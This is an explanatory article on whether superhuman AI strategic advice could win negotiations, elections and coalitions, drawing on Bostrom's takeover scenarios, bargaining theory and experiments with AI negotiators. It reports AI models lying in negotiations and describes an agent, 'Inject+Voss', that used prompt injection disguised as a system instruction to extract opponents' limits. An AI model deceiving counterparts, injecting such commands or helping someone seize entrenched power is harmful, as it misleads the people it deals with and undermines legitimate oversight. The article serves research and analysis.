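# Superhuman strategic advice in negotiation, diplomacy, elections and coalition-building

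## The claim and the steps it needs

Superhuman strategic advice is advice from an AI system, better than any human adviser could give, on how to deal with other people. It covers whom to approach, what to offer, what to keep quiet about and when to force a decision. The worry about such advice began in AI safety, but the subject also draws on the older study of bargaining, coalitions and elections. In its strongest form, the claim is that a politician, party or state could outmaneuver every rival with this advice alone, without any more money, votes or weapons than before.

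In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, five parties hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 seats. The leader of the 20-seat party has no army and no unusual funds. Each evening she describes the day's talks to an AI and asks what to do next. It advises her to meet the 10-seat party first, because that party's leader fears a new election more than he wants any ministry. It also advises her to offer the 25-seat party the finance ministry, which the largest party has already promised to one of its own members, and to call the vote on Thursday, before the largest party can improve its bid. She does all of this herself, and on Thursday she gets 55 votes and becomes prime minister.

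A good human politician could have managed that without help. The effect of far better advice depends on how much she is trying to win. She may want only that one vote. She may want to keep winning for years, on budgets, appointments and elections, against rivals who by now know what she is doing. Or she may want a position that nobody can reverse, however people vote and whoever joins forces. Proof that a machine negotiates well is decent evidence that its advice could win her the single vote, but very weak evidence that it could make her rule permanent.

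The AI in the story only answers questions and recommends actions, and people carry out every step. The woman it advises uses social means to win, influencing other people's choices through persuasion, offers, promises, timing and existing rules. Material means change the resources each side has, such as money, weapons or a new technology. Social gains can bring material ones over time, since whoever wins the finance ministry controls money by next year, but at the start the advice is her only advantage over her rivals.

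### From superpowers to advice

The largest possible gain is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as technological and other advantages great enough to achieve "complete world domination". The idea also applies at the scale of one country or alliance, where it means a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals combined.

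Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that a machine might use to gain such a lead. Hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence are mostly material. The other two are the ones that matter for politics. "Strategizing" means planning, forecasting and setting priorities well enough to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. "Social manipulation" means modeling and persuading people, and even getting states and organizations to adopt a course of action. A system has either of these superpowers only if its skill is high compared with that of its rivals and of the people it wants to influence, so if all five party leaders consult equally good machines, none of the machines has it.

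The idea of a machine that only talks is slightly older. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described an "Oracle AI", which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were concerned with whether this restriction would keep a superintelligent system with flawed goals from doing harm. In his book, Bostrom added that even an oracle that works as its makers intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and that the operator might have no right to that power and might not want to use it for the common good.

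This is the closest thing to an origin for the claim, but Bostrom's oracle can do more than the party leader's adviser. People can ask it for blueprints and build the weapon themselves, and much of his argument depends on those blueprints. His longest takeover scenario relies on mail-order DNA and tiny self-assembling machines. He mentions "hijacking political processes" only briefly and remarks that such routes may be needlessly slow. He writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough. But political work would require the accomplice to persuade a roomful of people, not just mix vials as in his scenario.

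In one passage, Bostrom comes close to describing a purely social victory. He imagines a leading power so far ahead that it could get other nations to disarm voluntarily by using propaganda to persuade most of their people of the virtues of global unity. He presents this as the extreme case of technological superiority and does not explain how the persuasion would work.

The political version appeared later, in the online discussion beneath Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested there that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as "strategic advisor" to one of them. He cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men recruited large numbers of local rebels. Another participant pointed out that the rebels joined because they wrongly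 expected to keep their advantage once the fighting ended. This is quite close to the claim, since outsiders built a coalition on a false promise. But the Spaniards also had superior arms, took rulers hostage, and carried diseases to which their opponents had no immunity, so their success does not show how much the alliance-building contributed on its own.

### Does extra intelligence help a leader?

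The best-known objection comes from the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argued against the fear that humans will lose control of AI, but most of their argument also applies to a human client with a machine adviser.

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, and that past some horizon the most elaborate model does no better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, their example, heavy computation beats simple methods by a wide margin over days but by very little over long periods. Politics involves long horizons and many people who are hard to predict, so they expect diminishing returns to intelligence there. They think an AI would make a formidable engineer but, at best, a slightly better chief executive than a human.

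Barak and Edelman cite data that Dal Bó and colleagues drew from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became members of parliament had scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average, mayors about 0.6, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and doctors 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top tenth of a percent, around three standard deviations above the average. They also doubt that being more intelligent makes someone much more persuasive, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone.

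The Swedish figures are weaker evidence than they look. A reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong explains that if anything besides intelligence matters for becoming a leader, selection on those other traits will lower leaders' average test scores, even where intelligence helps at every level. Suppose success depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of them intelligence, and leaders stand three standard deviations above the mean on the total. They will then average only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is not far from the real figures. In the same model, raising a leader's intelligence by three standard deviations and changing nothing else lifts the total by 0.95. This is a large gain, which moves that leader from roughly the best person in 740 to the best in 25,000. Nobody knows whether the model still holds for skill beyond the human range,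 and the gain leaves the other nine traits unchanged, since an adviser cannot give its client a warm manner or thirty years of friendships.

The argument from unpredictability is harder to dismiss. Vanessa Kosoy, in the same discussion, objected that it misapplies chaos theory. She argued that small errors overwhelm a forecast when a system stays within fixed bounds, and that the growth of resources and technology has no such bounds on the scales that matter. Barak answered that this growth is the predictable part, which a simple baseline already captures, and that the rest is noise. Another commenter noted that the essay seems to imply people are already close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy. That would be a remarkable coincidence, though a fairly low limit on possible performance would explain it.

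Another reply accepts the point about horizons. Coalition talks last weeks and campaigns last months, and both end in a vote. These timescales are much closer to the middle range where Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best, so their objection is weak against the claim that AI could help win a single contest, though it is strong against a plan to rule for decades. As for the dog, a human gets the bone more often than another dog does, usually by bargaining with something the dog wants more, and the success of that bargaining depends on what there is to offer.

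In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the more general assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, but Davis asked, "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

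More recent writers have mostly taken AI's usefulness for granted and argued about its limits. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that even with more computing power, political forecasting will stay less accurate than weather forecasting, because governments watch one another and adjust, while the weather doesn't change when people prepare for it. He also expects rival AI systems to compete with each other, inside governments as well as between them. Yet he grants that future systems will be "wonderfully persuasive", so he is much more skeptical of their foresight than of their influence.

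In *AI as Strategist*, Michael Mazarr (2026) is less sure that machines will remain advisers. Leaders may prefer to take ideas from an AI and keep most decisions for themselves, but he cites evidence that people hand over tiring and uncertain judgments to the models, a habit known as "cognitive surrender". He ran strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had the models react to one another's moves. The exercises pointed to dozens of moves a day and contests that could spiral toward conflict even when the models flagged the risk. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it rests on a small number of scenarios. It is still useful because it describes a world in which every side has an AI strategist and no side has clearly won.

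### Five premises

The full claim, that advice alone could carry someone to lasting dominance, requires five premises to all be true. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim would have about a 33 percent chance.

1. AI has, or will have, much more strategic skill than the best people. The comparison has to include whatever help those people can get, since a rival with a comparable machine cancels the lead. The premise is false if politics is so unpredictable that able humans already stand near the ceiling. It can also be true for too short a time to matter. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, among them the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the nearest follower trailed the leader by anything from one month to 60. A four-year parliamentary term is longer than four of those six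 leads.

2. The skill survives being carried out by a human. The adviser knows the negotiating room only through its client's account of it, and she has to speak the lines, keep her temper and improvise when somebody surprises her. She also has to believe the advice. Barak and Edelman compare a deep strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, so that the user must follow it blindly or not at all. Brenner recalls the Israeli intelligence chief who was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it would. If clients discard the moves they cannot understand, the advantage shrinks to what a clever human could have suggested anyway.

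3. Skill of that kind wins large stakes in bargaining, coalitions, elections and policy. Some games leave little room for it. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child. Politics would be like that if outcomes depended mainly on things no adviser can change, such as how voters already feel about the economy, or what each party could get by walking away from the talks. The premise needs contests in which the same resources, played differently, produce very different results.

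4. Rivals fail to unite against the winner. A leader who wants one premiership can do without this premise; one who wants to keep winning cannot. Her majority in the example is 55 to 45. If the 10-seat party changes sides, it becomes 45 to 55, and every success gives the others a better reason to make that party an offer. The premise is false if people notice who keeps winning and combine in time, even without knowing how she does it. It could hold if the advice includes ways of hiding her gains, or of sharing them widely enough that no opposing alliance can agree on terms.

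5. The position lasts without coercive power, meaning the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it. Only the claim of irreversible dominance needs this. Courts, officials and soldiers would have to go on obeying someone who cannot compel them, out of habit, self-interest or a belief in her right to rule. It is false if they can stop when obedience no longer suits them. The danger starts inside the winning group. Bostrom describes a hundred people of whom sixty seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty can then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can do the same to fifteen. He thinks the problem would not arise for an AI that acts as a single unified agent. An advice-only AI leaves it entirely in place, because every member of the ruling group is still a person with somewhere else to go.

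## What bargaining skill can win when alternatives are fixed

The third premise, that skill wins large stakes, is easiest to examine in a negotiation between only two sides. Suppose two towns, one north of a bay and one south, could build a joint port that would earn 100 million a year. Without an agreement, the northern town would earn 40 million a year from its own small harbor and the southern town 30 million from its own. These are their outside options, the best each can get if the negotiation fails. (Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) The outside options add up to 70 million, so an agreement creates a surplus of 30 million.

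The northern town will refuse anything below 40. The southern town will refuse anything that leaves it with less than 30, which means anything above 70 for the north. Both towns prefer any deal between those limits, called the bargaining range, to no deal. A perfect negotiator could get the north 70, or just below it. At 71 the southern officials would do better with their own harbor, and as long as they know that, no argument will make them sign. An adviser might find a way to convince them that their harbor is worth only 15, which could get the north more than 70, but this would be hard because they own the harbor and can read its accounts.

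### Where in the range the deal falls

The standard prediction comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), in which the mathematician John Nash set out conditions that he thought any rational bargain should meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If two people would pick a certain deal from a long list, they should still pick it after some of the other deals are removed. If their positions are exactly alike, they should gain equally. Nash proved that the only rule that meets his conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement.

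If the northern town gets x, the product of the two towns' gains is (x − 40)(70 − x). This is largest at x = 55, where each town gains 15 and the product is 225. At x = 60, the product is only 20 × 10, or 200. Whenever the two sides measure their gains in money, the rule gives each side its outside option plus half the surplus.

Suppose the north improves its harbor, raising its outside option from 40 to 50. The surplus shrinks to 20 and the north gets 50 + 10 = 60. It would also get 60 if damage to the southern harbor cut the south's outside option from 30 to 20. Neither change requires more bargaining skill. To gain the same 5 million by skill alone, the northern negotiator would have to win two thirds of the original surplus from an opponent who could otherwise hold her to half. Damaging the southern harbor would also raise the most the north could get through skill from 70 to 80, while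 improving the northern harbor would leave it at 70.

Nash assumed that the bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill", so his solution cannot show what skill is worth, but it does provide a baseline. A common extension drops this assumption and gives the north a share α of the surplus, between 0 and 1, for a total of 40 + 30α. Tact, nerve and superhuman advice all affect α, so they change only how the surplus of 30 is divided, not how the full 100 is.

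### Patience and the threat to leave

Nash's solution doesn't model the talks. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled them in 1982 as a series of alternating offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Suppose each round of delay makes a deal worth 10 percent less to both sides. The side making the offer keeps a share x and leaves 1 − x. If the other side refuses, it can make the next offer and keep x itself, which is worth 0.9x to it today. So the first side offers it that much, 1 − x = 0.9x, and keeps about 53 percent. The other side accepts at once, because it would gain nothing by waiting.

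When offers follow each other quickly, the advantage of going first fades and the split depends on how patient each side is. In the model described in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), each side's share approaches the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A party that discounts the future at 5 percent a year gets two thirds against one that discounts it at 10 percent. The paper also describes a version in which every round costs each side a fixed sum, and the side with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference. Knowing whose deadline comes first may therefore help a negotiator more than any argument, although advice cannot change a fixed deadline such as an election date.

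Outside options work differently in this model. Two equally patient towns would split the 100 million about equally. The northern mayor can threaten to walk out and gain 40 million by running her own harbor, but everyone knows she prefers 50, so the threat is empty. An outside option matters only if it beats what its owner would get by staying, and in that case the owner gets exactly the value of the option. Economists call this the outside option principle. The table compares this principle with Nash's solution and lists the north's figure first in each pair.

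| Outside options | Range for the north | Nash split | Alternating offers, equal patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 30 | 40 to 70 | 55 and 45 | 50 and 50 |
| 50 and 30 | 50 to 70 | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| 40 and 20 | 40 to 80 | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 and 30 | 60 to 70 | 65 and 35 | 60 and 40 |

Which column applies depends on what pushes the parties toward agreement. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares talks in which delay is costly with talks that might collapse at any moment. Both lead to Nash's solution when the pressure is slight, but "no agreement" means something different in each. If the danger is collapse, the parties should count what they would have afterwards, and the towns split 55 to 45. If the pressure comes from delay, they should count what they earn during the talks. Harbors that keep running during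 the talks bring in 40 and 30, so the split is again 55 to 45. If the mayor can reopen her harbor only by leaving the talks for good, the split is 50 to 50, and the usual advice to improve one's alternative may be wasted. Raising hers from 40 to 50 would gain her nothing, although raising it to 60 would gain her 10.

People don't bargain quite as the models predict. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, a laboratory study with unequally patient players, learning and fairness shaped the results along with rational calculation, and the model that fitted best included a bias toward refusing unfair offers. That bias makes it harder to get 70. It is also harder because, as the economist Rasmusen points out, whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. At 69 to 31, the northern town would lose 29 if the talks failed and the southern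 town only 1.

Some people bargain consistently better than others. In *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?*, Elfenbein and colleagues (2008) compared the same people's results across several negotiations. Stable differences between individuals explained 46 percent of the variation in objective results, though few of the personality traits they measured predicted who would do well. Sharma and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and several personality traits all helped to predict outcomes, so intelligence is probably part of bargaining skill. But the 46 percent figure only describes variation among people doing the same exercise. It doesn't show how much skill matters compared with a better outside option, or how well a negotiator beyond the human range would do.

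### When the outside option is war

The political scientist James Fearon applied the same reasoning to states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, two states divide a disputed territory, and either can fight for all of it. Suppose state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do each side damage equivalent to 0.1 of the territory. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so A will accept no less than 0.5 of the territory and B will concede no more than 0.7.

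The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting. Even a very skilled diplomat could not get A 0.75 from a well-informed opponent. If A's army improved until its chance of winning was 0.75, the range would shift to 0.65–0.85, and even a clumsy diplomat would get A at least 0.65.

If war costs each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.9, and three fifths of the territory depends on bargaining. This suggests that diplomatic skill matters most between states that would ruin each other by fighting, and least where war would do little damage. Fearon measures the costs relative to the value of the prize, so the range is also wide when neither side cares much about it.

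War wastes resources, so some peaceful deal should always be better for both sides. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to find one. Part of his answer is that leaders have private information about their armies and their resolve, meaning how much cost they will bear before they concede, and they have reason to lie about both. Suppose A knows that B's cost of fighting is either 0.3, with probability 60 percent, or 0.1. B will accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. It will accept a demand of 0.9 only if its cost is high, and otherwise there is a war, which is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 therefore brings A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That is more than 0.7, so A does better to make the larger demand and accept a 40 percent chance of war.

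A learns nothing by asking B how much it would bear, because if a tough answer led A to demand less, B would give a tough answer whatever the truth. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had discounted such warnings in advance. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before Japan's war with Russia in 1904, Japanese leaders knew that their army was much better than the Russians believed, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

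A state can make its words believable by accepting a burden or risk that a less determined state would avoid. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making statements that would lose leaders support at home if they backed down. Only the last is mainly talk, and it depends on voters or colleagues who will punish a retreat. These methods can also increase the danger, because a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it would fight.

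### What an ideal negotiator cannot do

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information limits what any bargaining procedure can achieve. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know privately what a good is worth to them, and their possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists. If both take part voluntarily and pursue their own interests, and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more. The buyer gains by understating the good's value and the seller by overstating it, and rewarding both for honesty would cost more than the trades bring in.

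Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Even the best procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only about 16 percent of the total gains, because the missed trades are the smaller ones. Even two perfect negotiators would therefore fail to make some deals that would have helped them both. Fearon cites the theorem when he suggests that private information may cause more trouble when the bargaining range is narrow.

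The theorem does not apply to the two towns if both know that the port is worth building, because some fixed split would then suit them both. It also assumes that each side's true value stays private, so it no longer applies if an adviser can work out the other side's value from its budget, its past behavior and its leaders' speeches.

### Advice that changes the game

The argument so far assumes that the size of the deal, the alternatives and each side's knowledge are fixed. A defender of the claim would reply that the best advice changes them. An adviser might find something new to trade, another partner, the rival's true limit, or a way to make a threat or promise believable. How much words alone can achieve varies considerably among these.

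Nash's barter example shows what new trades can add. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them, and six of the nine are worth more to one man than to the other. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth more to Bill than to Jack, but with no money available it serves as part of the payment. If they also had money, and valued it on the same scale as the objects, each could hand over only the objects that the other valued more. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and Nash's rule would give each of them 9. Finding such trades takes no extra resources, only attention and arithmetic, and a machine could plausibly search thousands of packages that tired negotiators would miss. The possible gain has no fixed limit until somebody has listed everything the two sides could trade.

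But both sides usually share that gain, and they need to have something to trade. Fearon points out that states once settled disputes by selling land, as France did with Louisiana, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Such purchases require money as well as the idea. Custom can rule out other solutions. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of letting the two candidates take turns.

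Finding a new partner also starts with talking. If the northern mayor's adviser notices that a shipping company would pay 60 million a year for her harbor, one telephone call raises her outside option by 20 million, which is worth 10 million to her under either method in the table. She gains this leverage without spending her own money. This may be the best case for the claim in two-party bargaining, because an improvement that looks material required only information. But there may be no such company, and the south can look for one too.

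An outside option that still has to be negotiated is less certain than a signed offer. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. If one values the good at 10 and the other at 8, the outside option principle predicts a price of about 8. They found that any price from 5 to 10 can result, depending on what everyone expects to happen after a failed round. If everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer, the buyers hardly compete and the price can fall to 5. If the stronger buyer expects that a refusal will lead the seller into long, fruitless talks with the weaker one, the price can approach 10. They also show that fairly mild limits on such expectations bring the price back to 8. Still, if someone can shape these expectations, there is unusual room for skill even when resources are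 fixed, though the model does not explain how anyone would shape them.

Learning the rival's true limit takes the fewest resources of all. In the example of the two states, A could expect 0.74 of the territory when it had to guess B's cost of fighting. If A's adviser could tell which kind of opponent B was, A would demand 0.9 from one kind and 0.7 from the other, averaging 0.82 and avoiding war. A would gain 8 percent of the territory, but it still couldn't get more than B would concede to avoid a war. Rivals will also start to plant false clues once they suspect that their speeches and budgets reveal their limits.

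Commitment is the most powerful of these methods and the least like ordinary cleverness. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer often gains by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than that. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

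The northern mayor could do the same if her council forbade her to accept less than 68 and then adjourned until after the deadline. The southern town would have to choose between 32 with a deal and 30 without one. That would bring her within 2 million of the ceiling without any persuasion, but she would need a council, a law and a way to prove that both were real. Just announcing a final offer would not be enough, because, as Binmore and colleagues note, an opponent can dismiss it as bombast unless the person who made it would want to carry it out.

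Some commitments need little more than speech. Schelling describes union leaders who want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that the company can easily pay $2 and that negotiators who come back with much less are incompetent. The leaders would then lose their jobs if they settled for $1.60, and management knows it. An AI that only gives advice could write those speeches, but it could not supply the union or the reputation that a public pledge puts at risk.

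Schelling also doubted that intelligence is always an advantage in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a person who really is stubborn. This could be harder still for a leader whose opponents know she uses a machine to find her best response, because they would expect her to give way whenever that was sensible.

Commitments can also conflict. If the southern council has meanwhile forbidden its mayor to accept less than 45 million, the two demands add up to 113 million, and both towns go back to their small harbors. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models bargaining in which both sides can commit publicly before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share they claim. If each round of delay costs 10 percent, as in the earlier example, the side that moves second ends up slightly ahead, with about 53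 percent. Commitment is therefore worth very little when both sides can use it, even though it would win nearly everything for a side that alone could commit.

Promises raise the opposite difficulty, because the side making one has to bind itself to be generous later. Fearon considers a state that is about to become much stronger. Suppose its rival has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 20 percent chance from next year on. The disputed territory is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total after discounting, and a war would cost the rival 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the rival. If the growing state hands over everything this year but from next year concedes only what the rival could get by fighting then, peace is worth only 1.9 to the rival. Both would prefer a lasting compromise to war, but they know the growing state would have every reason to break it next year.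 Better wording will not make the promise believable. The growing state might make it believable by giving up some of the strength it is about to gain, and Fearon notes that it can have good reason to do so.

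## AI negotiators against people in two-party bargaining

When outside options are fixed, bargaining skill changes only how two sides divide the surplus, and an experiment can measure that division directly. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having MBA students who were finishing a negotiation course bargain against GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Each side received private instructions listing what every possible term was worth to it and what it would have without a deal. They then exchanged typed messages for up to six rounds. A side's score was its gain over its outside option, divided by the two sides' total gain, so an even split counts as 50 percent whatever the subject of the talks.

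In one case, a student was selling a property and GPT-5 was buying it. Price was the only issue, so each side could gain only what the other lost. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus and the students took 39.7 percent. In half of these sessions, GPT-5 ran with extra software that tracked the other side's apparent preferences and planned each round. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students both with and without this software.

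In the port example, a share of 60.3 percent would give the northern town 40 + 0.603 × 30, or about 58 million, instead of the 55 million it gets from an even split. Under Nash's solution, the town could get the same result by raising its harbor's income from 40 million to about 46 million, so GPT-5's lead over a trained student was worth about as much as a 15 percent increase in the harbor's income.

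Even this result may overstate GPT-5's skill, because it was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI agents did better as buyers than as suppliers, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer.

Zhu and colleagues had students negotiate against GPT-5, which used planning software, in a hiring case where a recruiter and a job candidate had to settle several terms at once. They taught the students beforehand to trade concessions across issues, set the case as a take-home final assignment, and varied who played which role. Over 40 sessions, the students took 53.8 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the result was roughly a draw.

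The AI beat the students at haggling but not in the more complicated hiring case. The complexity of the deal could explain this difference, but so could the students' better preparation for the hiring case or their being able to work on it at home.

### Creating value and claiming it

A negotiator's share of the surplus doesn't measure how large the surplus was. Suppose the two towns notice that a ferry terminal would add 10 million a year to the port's earnings, which raises the surplus from 30 million to 40 million. A northern negotiator who gets 46.2 percent of the larger surplus ends up with 58.5 million, slightly more than with 60.3 percent of the smaller surplus. The southern town gets 51.5 million with the terminal and 41.9 million without it. Negotiation researchers call finding additions like the terminal "creating value" and getting a larger share of the surplus "claiming value".

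Zhu and colleagues measured value creation with another job-offer case, in which students negotiated with each other and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The 23 pairs of students reached 87.4 percent of the largest possible surplus on average. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 percent, significantly worse than the students, but with the planning software it did about as well as they did.

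For a company that negotiates thousands of contracts, this is a good reason to use AI. AI is less useful to a politician who wants to outmaneuver a rival, because the rival usually gets part of any value the talks create. Only one party's leader can be prime minister, even if a cleverer coalition agreement gives both parties more of the policies they each care about.

### Friendly and ruthless agents

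The best evidence on bargaining style comes from a competition that MIT researchers ran between AI agents. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked volunteers to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and the terms of a job. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports more than 180,000 negotiations in total.

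One volunteer named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to win by ruthless tactics, with no concern for fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

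Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm AI agents did better mainly because more of their talks ended in a deal. MIT Sloan presents this as a victory for warmth, but in the talks that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more than submissive ones. Suppose a ruthless northern negotiator gets 65 million when she closes a deal but closes only 40 percent of them, while a friendly one gets 54 million and closes 90 percent. With the old harbor as a fallback worth 40 million, the ruthless negotiator averages 50 million and the friendly one 52.6 million. If the southern town were desperate enough to sign with the ruthless negotiator 60 percent of the time, she would average 55 million. The better style therefore depends partly on how easily the other side can leave.

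The overall winner, "NegoMate", owed its success to preparation. Its instructions made the model work out its goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and when to walk away before each negotiation began. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Negotiation textbooks have recommended this kind of preparation for decades, but people rarely have time to do it thoroughly.

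The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", relied on prompt injection, the hiding of commands for an AI inside an ordinary message. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and falsely assured them that it would not see the answer. Whenever an opponent later made a worse offer than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 percent. The same trick might work on software that reads a party leader's messages and drafts her replies, though it would hardly work on the leader herself.

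Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was a small, cheap model when OpenAI released it in July 2024 and is now almost two and a half years old. The competition is therefore better evidence about bargaining styles than about how well AI bargains today. It also could not compare models. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a small market where Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

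People may tolerate more ruthlessness than these agents did, at least in a single deal. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) had a buyer based on ChatGPT negotiate with business students in two experiments and with professional negotiators in a third. The buyer got larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when it was instructed to be competitive rather than collaborative. But the human suppliers trusted the competitive buyer less, were less satisfied and had less desire to deal with it again. They also became more insistent and intimidating themselves. The study is useful because it included professionals, but it compared only two versions of the AI, so it can't show whether a human buyer would have done better or worse.

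### Lying and reputation

Zhu and colleagues also examined honesty in talks between different AI models. They used AI judges to find lies in the transcripts and to score how each negotiator would come across, and checked the judges' ratings against those of human readers. Lie rates varied widely. Grok 4's was about 11 percent, for example, and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 40 percent. Rates were often higher when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 23 percent in talks with several issues and 50 percent in talks about price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss falls back on stories about costs, deadlines and rival offers, which the other side cannot check.

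People also invent alternative offers when bargaining, though perhaps less often than AI models do. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a simulated house sale, in which OpenAI's o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7 percent of the time and humans did so 3 percent of the time.

In PieArena, models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus. An increase of one standard deviation in relative lying went with a gain of 1.9 percentage points, or about 600,000 out of 30 million in the port example. A similar increase in relative reputation went with a loss of 1.8 points. These are only correlations, and hard bargaining may itself lead a model to lie more, seem less pleasant and claim more.

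The results for GPT-5.2 are more worrying than the size of these effects, because it had one of the highest lie rates, about 34 percent, and also one of the two best reputation scores. A human negotiator who lied that often and still seemed trustworthy could keep doing it for some time. But each negotiation ended with a single deal, so opponents had no chance to discover a lie and retaliate. They would have that chance in a parliament, where the same people have to deal with each other again the following week.

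### Where language models bargain badly

AI negotiators look much weaker in some recent experiments, although most of these tested old or small models. In one house-sale exercise, the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled halfway, at $230,000. When Shah and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini play both sides, the typical price was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. The models playing the seller often revealed their lowest price early.

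Shah and colleagues then changed the two sides' deadlines and outside options, which had little effect on how the models bargained. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the typical price was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in the stronger position. They concluded that better models do not bargain better. But they tested only four small models, these three and o4-mini, and the newest dates from April 2025, 20 months ago.

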